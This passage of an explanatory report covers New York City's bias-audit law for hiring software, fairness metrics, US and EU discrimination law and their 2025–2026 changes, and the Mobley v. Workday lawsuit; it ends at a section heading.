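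Surveys can also show why people do not complain. Gallup found that victims had told someone, usually a bank, about 79% of scams, but had reported only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. This federal reporting rate was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more, so federal complaint files overrepresent expensive scams. When the victim had not reported the scam, 58% of respondents said a reason was being unsure where to report it. An agency can respond by creating one well-publicised place to complain, and can repeat the question a year later to see whether it worked.

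Public attitudes are relevant to how a government designs its rules. In the UK survey, 65% said a right to appeal against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology. This is a reason to consider such a right, but not evidence that existing decisions are wrong. Concern about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59% between the two rounds of the survey, but the institutes questioned different people each time and added Northern Ireland in the second round. They treat such changes as indications of a trend.

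Anyone planning to act on a survey should read the original questionnaire and results. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds most U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026) reported that more than two in three adults were scammed that year, but the Gallup study it cited found 6%. The article's figure may instead be the share of adults who call scams a major threat, which was two-thirds.

A national survey cannot show that a particular company broke the law. But if many people report that an employer's software rejected them unfairly, a regulator has grounds to demand the employer's records and can use them to see whom the software rejected. Researchers can check compliance with some legal duties without surveying the public. In New York City, they checked 391 employers for legally required notices about hiring software.

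## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires the notices that researchers looked for there. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers may use certain software to screen candidates only if, within the past year, an independent auditor has compared its results for men and women and for different ethnic groups. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit. These summaries contain figures that outsiders would not normally see, and researchers have used them to study how much such audits reveal.

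### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools". These are processes based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines "substantially". A tool meets this standard if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people.

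Whether a tool is covered therefore depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One counts the score as 40% of its decision, and the interview and references as 30% each. The other counts the score as 30%, the interview as 40% and the references as 30%. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the program would give the same candidate the same score in both cases.

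The law applies to screening at any stage, but only once someone has applied for a specific job. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't need an audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. The law would therefore not cover a program that never invited women to apply, however few women were hired.

At least ten business days before using a covered tool, employers must notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but employers do not have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

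### What the auditor calculates

An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and has no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer is responsible for making sure an audit has been done, but a vendor may commission one and share it with its customers.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who were selected. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio.

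Some tools only give scores. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all candidates and calculates

scoring rate = candidates in the group who score above the median / all candidates in the group.

The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the rate of the highest-scoring group. Auditors repeat these calculations for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The law does not require comparisons by age or disability.

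DCWP illustrates the method with an invented tool that picks candidates for interviews. It selects 215 of 412 White men (52.2%), the highest rate of any combination, and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%), so the impact ratio for Black men is 0.81. Only one of the 14 combinations, Native American women, has a ratio below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of 17 women in this group, a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rule would let an auditor omit this ratio because the group makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary would still have to justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate.

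The scoring rate has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how far above the median candidates score. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of those are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

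The law doesn't set a passing score. In DCWP's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and an employer that published this figure would have met its audit duty. DCWP confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP refers complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

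### When the four-fifths rule and a significance test disagree

Most readers of an audit compare its ratios with the federal rule of thumb of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. It is not the legal standard for discrimination, and it takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test does. The usual test for two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

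where p is the selection rate for both groups together. If z is above 1.96, the difference is significant at the conventional 5% level. The p-value in the table below is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups really had the same chance of selection.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 100 | 1,000 |
| Selection rates | 50% and 39% | 50% and 45% |
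| Impact ratio | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 1.57 | 2.24 |
| p-value | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Significant at 5%? | No | Yes |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.57 to 1.07 | 0.82 to 0.99 |

Employer A fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could easily have produced the difference. With 160 applicants in each group, the difference between the same rates would have been statistically significant. Employer B passes the rule, although its data are good evidence of a real but smaller disparity. The investigator who compared 60 of 400 women with 100 of 500 men, a ratio of 0.75, would find a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

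The confidence intervals explain why the verdicts disagree. Employer A's data are compatible with both equal treatment and a very large disparity. At the 95% level, Employer B's data rule out both equal treatment and a ratio below 0.8. The city requires neither an interval nor a test, so readers of a summary have to calculate them from the published counts.

An audit that compares many groups also tends to produce low ratios by chance. Suppose each of the 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity has 50 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection. The highest observed selection rate would typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of about 0.61. The formula makes this worse by dividing every rate by the highest one, which is probably high partly by chance.

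### What employers published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The researchers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, spent hundreds of hours searching because the city keeps no central collection and employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, where each audit is the set of results for one tool and one position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

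In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. When each breakdown (such as the one by race) was counted as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those sets, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths that of White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern. Small groups often produce low ratios by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't show that half of the tools discriminate, but the tools with low ratios deserve a closer look.

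Auditors did not always follow the official formula. It divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. The auditors had compared groups with one that was not the most selected, in one case apparently because they excluded small groups when choosing it. For some tools, the formula itself is misleading. If a plagiarism detector flags 6% of Black candidates and 2% of White candidates, Black candidates are the "most selected" group, with a ratio of 1.00, and White candidates get 0.33, which wrongly suggests that the tool put White candidates at a disadvantage. Gerchick and colleagues left such tools out of their analysis of ratios.

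The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem. Auditors normally have to use historical data from real candidates. They may use test data, which can be artificial, if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined that term or set any standard for test data. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the type in the other 9%. One auditor invented candidates' scores with a random number generator. If such scores take no account of sex or race, any difference between groups is due to chance, and nothing can be learned about the tool from the audit. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

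Audits based on real records can also mislead, because an auditor may pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose one employer's tool selects 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50. Other employers using the tool select 380 of 950 men and 380 of 950 women. The pooled rates are 40.0% for men and 39.0% for women, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.98. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at no single employer, if one group applies more often to the most selective employers.

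Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Some employers published apparently identical results for the same vendor's tools, so they may have shared an analysis. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not determine when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish that date. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of the candidates.

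### How much missing data could matter

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some candidates was missing. Several had more candidates with missing data than with known data. DCWP does not allow auditors to infer the missing data, for example from people's names. This prevents errors from bad guesses, but it means the published ratios leave out everyone whose group is unknown. Auditors only have to report how many such people there were.

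Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing candidates could change each ratio. They assumed that all of them belonged to the group in question, and that the tool had either rejected or selected every one. The group's selection rate must then lie between

selected / (known + unknown) and (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown).

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.40/0.5 = 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But another 60 applicants did not state their ethnicity. If all 60 belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, the group's selection rate is 40/160, or 0.25, and the ratio is 0.50. If all 60 belonged to the group and the tool selected them, the rate is 100/160, or 0.625, and the ratio is 1.25. The true ratio could therefore be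 anywhere from 0.50 to 1.25, assuming the comparison rate stays at 0.5.

Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers could calculate limits had a lower limit below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. If the group in the example made up a third of the known applicants, it would account for 20 of the 60 unknown ones, and the ratio would lie between 0.67 and 1.00.

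Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, and even the 28% assumes the worst case for the missing members of each group, that the tool rejected them all. The percentages therefore don't estimate how many tools actually fall below the threshold. The researchers preferred the first assumption because it requires the least guesswork. Earlier research also suggested that people who withhold such data are unlikely to have the same mix of backgrounds as those who provide it.

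Employers could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because they know which candidates the tool selected. If it selected 24 of the 60 applicants whose race is unknown, the ratio would be lowest if only the 36 rejected applicants belonged to the group (40/136 divided by 0.5, or 0.59) and highest if only the 24 selected applicants did (64/124 divided by 0.5, or 1.03). Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for candidates with missing data, which the law does not currently require.

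### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

These figures come only from employers that published something, and most did not. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in the first months of enforcement. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Surveys suggest that much larger shares of employers use hiring software, but this gap does not by itself show that nearly all of them were breaking the law.

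The researchers explain why that conclusion doesn't follow. An employer that has posted nothing may:

- use no such tool;
- use one without having heard of the law;
- have decided that its tool is not covered;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but keep it private to limit legal risk;
- notify candidates by email or post;
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law by continuing to use a covered tool while it looks for an auditor, or acting legally because it gives the interview slightly more weight than the software's score. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had shown compliance, but not those that had failed to comply.

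Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio of 0.6 could support a rejected candidate's discrimination case, which can cost an employer far more than the fines, which in theory could reach $547,500 a year. Employers with bad results have the most to gain from deciding that the law does not cover them, so the published audits may be more favourable than a random sample. This may help to explain why, as Gerchick and colleagues note, 96% of the 386 ratios in the student investigators' audits were above 0.8. Their own finding was that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. Both figures can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

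### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The most detailed summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law and so has a commercial interest in how the city enforces it.

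DCWP had checked 32 companies with published audits, which it identified through work by Cornell University and the ACLU, and had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. One company may account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved. Neither review covered employers that published no audit.

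Two public bodies reviewed the same cases and reached very different results, which suggests that at least one review was unreliable. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which likely explains the difference. Still, the 17 are only potential violations until someone investigates them.

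DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Since candidates may also never learn that software has scored them, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to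 investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. Interviews could show how much weight an employer gives a score, which outsiders cannot learn from the employer's website. But if the department interviews employers only after a complaint, it will miss most of those that publish nothing.

### Rules and enforcement in 2026

The city does not appear to have changed the audit rules in 2026. In August, DCWP's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the original statute, rule and answers to common questions. The official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, showed no later amendment as of July. Neither page lists fines or cases, so they do not show whether DCWP has penalised anyone under the law in 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in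 2025, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm sent to clients in November, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new Research and Analytics Division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Prices and subscriptions are prominent among the department's recent initiatives, so it will have to divide its attention between them and hiring software. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

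The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The most useful information for enforcing Local Law 144 would be whether employers that have published no audit use hiring software, and how much weight they give to its output.

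## Fairness metrics and discrimination law

New York's audits use the impact ratio, but computer scientists have defined many other measures of fairness, most of which take account of whether the tool's decisions were right. These measures can contradict each other, and none of them is the legal test for discrimination in the United States or the EU. Courts treat a disparity as a reason to ask what caused it and whether the employer could have avoided it.

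### Four fairness metrics

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and an investigator somehow knows which of them would do it well. In group A, 500 applicants are suitable, and a screening tool recommends 400 of them along with 100 unsuitable ones. In group B, 200 are suitable, and the tool recommends 160 of them along with 40 unsuitable ones. Four common metrics give different verdicts:

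- *Demographic parity* requires the tool to recommend the same share of each group. It recommends 50% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.40, so it fails.
- *Equal opportunity* requires suitable applicants to have the same chance of a recommendation in each group. The chance is 80% in both, so the tool passes.
- *Equal false-positive rates* require unsuitable applicants to have the same chance of a recommendation. The chance is 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 5% in group B (40 of 800), so the tool fails.
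- *Predictive parity* requires recommended applicants to be equally likely to be suitable. In both groups 80% of them are, so the tool passes.

### Why the metrics conflict

The tool's failures follow from the difference in *base rates*, the share of each group that is suitable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict from an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes:

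FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants the tool misses.

The identity comes from counting. The tool correctly recommends a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct recommendation it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is a quarter of one if PPV is 0.8. Dividing the wrong recommendations by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, the results are:

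Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%

If the first two quantities are equal across groups but the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too. Better engineering can shrink this gap, but the gap disappears only if the tool never recommends an unsuitable person.

An employer could try to satisfy a different metric by changing how the tool treats group B. The last two columns show the possible results.

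| | Group A | Group B at present | Group B with group A's error rates | Group B with group A's selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, of 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 320 | 500 |
| Suitable people recommended | 400 | 160 | 160 | 180 |
| Suitable people's chance | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Unsuitable people's chance | 20% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of recommended who are suitable | 80% | 80% | 50% | 36% |

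Matching group A's error rates would mean recommending 120 more unsuitable people from group B and no additional suitable ones, which would help nobody. Matching group A's selection rate would help 20 more suitable people, but most of the people recommended from group B would then be unsuitable.

Which error matters depends on the tool's purpose. A false positive in hiring gives someone an undeserved chance, while in criminal justice it can keep someone in jail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of Black people and 23% of White people as higher risk. Its developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups.

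The recorded base rates may be wrong. An employer usually learns how well people work only if it hires them, and then often from managers' ratings. If managers underrate group B, that group's recorded base rate is too low, and a tool can achieve predictive parity by reproducing the managers' prejudice. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar fault.

### Disparate impact in the United States

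Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits intentional discrimination (disparate treatment). It also prohibits some practices that have unequal effects, regardless of the employer's intent (disparate impact). The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A disparate-impact case that reaches trial has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

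First, the person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. Rejected applicants from group B could cite the impact ratio of 0.40, but they would also have to show that the tool caused it. If recruiters had already removed most of group B's best candidates, the tool might not be the cause.

The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It could offer evidence that 80% of the people the tool recommends do the job well. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

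Selection rates therefore matter most at the first step, predictive accuracy at the second, and how the tool compares with alternatives at the third. A tool that violates demographic parity can be lawful, and one that satisfies predictive parity can still be unlawful if a better alternative was available.

Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-off scores according to race or sex. A developer who equalises a metric by giving each group its own threshold, a standard technique in the research literature, could therefore expose an employer to a claim of intentional discrimination.

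### Indirect discrimination in the EU

European law calls the equivalent concept indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage". The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives apply similar definitions to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, though they do not all cover the same areas of life.

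No EU directive sets a numerical threshold for how large a disparity must be to count as indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller disparity could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords later found the persistent disparity sufficient but accepted the government's justification for the rule. Under a fixed threshold of 0.8, a ratio of 0.89 would have passed, and the courts would not have examined the justification.

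Some disadvantages cannot be measured by a selection rate. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, so residents could not easily read them. Elsewhere it put them at an ordinary height. The European Court of Justice held that a particular disadvantage need not be serious or obvious, and it considered the stigma for residents as well as the inconvenience.

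### How much of the judgement can software make?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that developers cannot turn this case law into a rule that a machine can apply. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence is sufficient, and they have often relied on common sense instead of statistics. A developer who picks a metric and a threshold in advance is making decisions that the law leaves to judges.

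The choice of comparison shows what they mean. Suppose the 2,000 applicants had applied for two different jobs, and the employer selected the same share of each group for each job:

| | Selection rate | Selected from group A | Selected from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60% | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Job 2 | 10% | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Both jobs | – | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |

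The overall impact ratio is 0.40, but the ratio within each job is 1.00. If applicants freely chose which job to apply for, comparing them within each job is probably fairer to the employer. If the employer's website steered group B towards the second job, that comparison would hide the discrimination. Software can calculate both ratios, but the selection data do not show which one a court should use.

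Wachter and colleagues propose that courts routinely receive a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted applicants, within categories such as the job applied for. For example, Group B makes up 62% of all rejected applicants and 29% of accepted ones, but within each job its two shares are equal. A judge would still decide whether the categories are legitimate and whether any remaining disparity is justified.

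Research on less discriminatory models offers a strong reply. Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, because small choices about data, variables or random starting values change the result. Some will have smaller disparities than others. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore have a duty to make a reasonable search for these less discriminatory models. Such a search automates part of the work that both legal systems require by producing evidence on whether the employer had an alternative or whether its chosen means were necessary.

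If a company trains 200 models and picks the one with the best impact ratio, part of that model's advantage will be luck, and the ratio will probably be worse for new applicants. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) find that definitions based only on numbers have this problem, and conclude that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. They also find that the mathematical and computational obstacles to searching for a less discriminatory model are fairly weak, which makes it harder for a company to justify not searching.

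The reply therefore limits the original argument but does not refute it. A machine can find a model that raises the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.80 and loses half a percentage point of accuracy, but someone still has to decide whether that model is "equally effective".

### What changed in American law in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has withdrawn federal agencies from disparate-impact enforcement in stages.

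| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 tells agencies to stop using disparate impact |
| 10 December 2025 | The Justice Department publishes the end of its disparate-impact rules under Title VI |
| 9 June 2026 | The Justice Department issues its opinion on Title VII |
| 30 June 2026 | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announces the end of its affirmative-action guidelines |
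| 8 December 2026 | The EEOC votes to rescind its standards for selection procedures and to end annual workforce reports |

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers recipients of federal money. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, arguing that the law prohibits only intentional discrimination and gives agencies no power to prohibit unintended effects. The repeal matters because only agencies could enforce such rules after the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue to enforce them.

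Title VII is different because its text includes disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel calls the EEOC's interpretation unconstitutional but would keep a narrower form of the doctrine, accepting liability only where a disparity points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and common requirements such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well, including on cost. The employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

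The main argument for this reading is that liability for disparities pushes employers to discriminate on purpose. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better and it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so an employer worried about numbers alone would be tempted to adopt quotas.

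Defenders of the older reading can point to *Griggs* itself. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the employer because Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The employer required a high-school education and a general intelligence test. The 2026 opinion presumes that requirements such as high-school graduation and aptitude tests are job-related. It attributes the *Griggs* ruling to strong signs of deliberate discrimination, including a new test that the company imposed on the day Title VII took effect. The company may have discriminated deliberately, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on that.

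The new reading would also make most hiring software very hard to challenge. A model that learns to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment may disadvantage women without anyone intending it, and a developer can nearly always give a plausible reason why its model's predictions relate to the job.

The opinion describes even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that picks a model because it has a smaller racial disparity might fit that description. Yet the opinion also treats refusing an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative as evidence of discrimination. *Ricci* suggests a way to avoid this conflict, since the Supreme Court said there that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they use it. Searching for a less discriminatory model during development is therefore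 safer than changing the model after seeing who was rejected.

Acting on an audit became riskier on 30 June, when the EEOC (2026) announced that it had voted the day before to rescind guidelines from 1979. The guidelines let employers take account of race or sex to correct disparities they found in their own practices. The EEOC considered them contrary to Title VII, which protects every individual equally. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

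### The four-fifths rule after December 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The rule was a guide for agencies on when to look more closely, but it did not bind courts, and a ratio of 0.81 could still be unlawful.

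The EEOC has approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The news site TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that the vote was 2–1 and that the rescission covers the four-fifths rule. In its July agenda, the EEOC had expected the rescission to take effect in January 2027.

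The federal government's personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC's decision does not automatically bind other agencies. In June 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) among federal contracting rules.

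Employers also lose the guidelines' explanation of how to validate a test, that is, how to show that it predicts or represents job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the burden of documentation, counting 34 essential items for one type of validation study alone. But courts had long accepted the method, and National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes it as a safe harbour that employers could use to prove business necessity. It is unclear whether judges will keep using the same principles. An employer that stops validating its software may later have no evidence for the business necessity defence, which the statute still requires it to prove.

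On the day it voted on the guidelines, the EEOC also ended the annual reports in which large employers break down their workforce by race, sex and type of job. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, contends that companies have used the data to favour some groups, and that investigators can still subpoena what they need. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove. The reports covered employees, so they did not show applicants' selection rates, but they helped investigators decide which employers to examine.

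### What still binds employers

Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain in force because no agency can repeal a statute, and rejected applicants and state agencies can still use them. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the June opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Both agree that it is not a court ruling.

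Impact ratios and significance tests mean what they meant in 2024, but federal agencies are now much less likely to act on them. Employers have to weigh the risk of measuring disparities in their hiring against the risk of not knowing about them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion complicates decisions on whether to keep testing for disparities. National Law Review advises employers to continue, but to work through their lawyers so that the results stay confidential. That may be prudent for employers, but it leaves regulators, researchers and applicants with less to examine.

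State law now matters more, and it is also changing. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required employers that use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies objected that its duties were costly and vague, while consumer and labour groups wanted a duty to prevent harm. In 2026, before those duties took effect, the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law replaces the duty to manage the risk of discrimination with duties of disclosure and procedure, mainly notices, explanations and human review of unfavourable decisions. Colorado's general ban on employment discrimination still covers decisions made with software.

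### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched private lawsuit is against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley says that employers using the software rejected him from more than 100 jobs, and he and others allege discrimination based on race, age and disability. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, relying on guidance that included its *Select Issues* (2023), which applied disparate-impact law to hiring algorithms. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency later deleted that guidance.

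In May 2025 the federal court in northern California provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the judge found the applicants similar enough to proceed together because they alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday can ask the court to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence. Whether employers set up the software differently may then matter a great deal, since a disparity across all employers combined might not exist at each one.

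Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026), although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted it. The Justice Department's June opinion does not directly affect the age claim because it expressly excludes age discrimination. However, the age law's test is more lenient for employers, who can justify a disparity by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

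On 22 June the judge also let claims under California law proceed, including those of people who live and applied for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, attribute this to the allegation that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. The judge accepted that a software company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), she dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes she had permitted, without deciding whether it was true. She let stand a disability claim based on the theory that software can infer illness from gaps in employment.

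Workday denies the allegations and says its AI tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would help against a charge of intentional discrimination, but even without being trained to use age, a tool can disadvantage older people by using the year they graduated. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, and the exchange of evidence was continuing, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Her rulings so far concern which claims may go forward, not whether the software discriminated against anyone.

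### The draft European standard on bias

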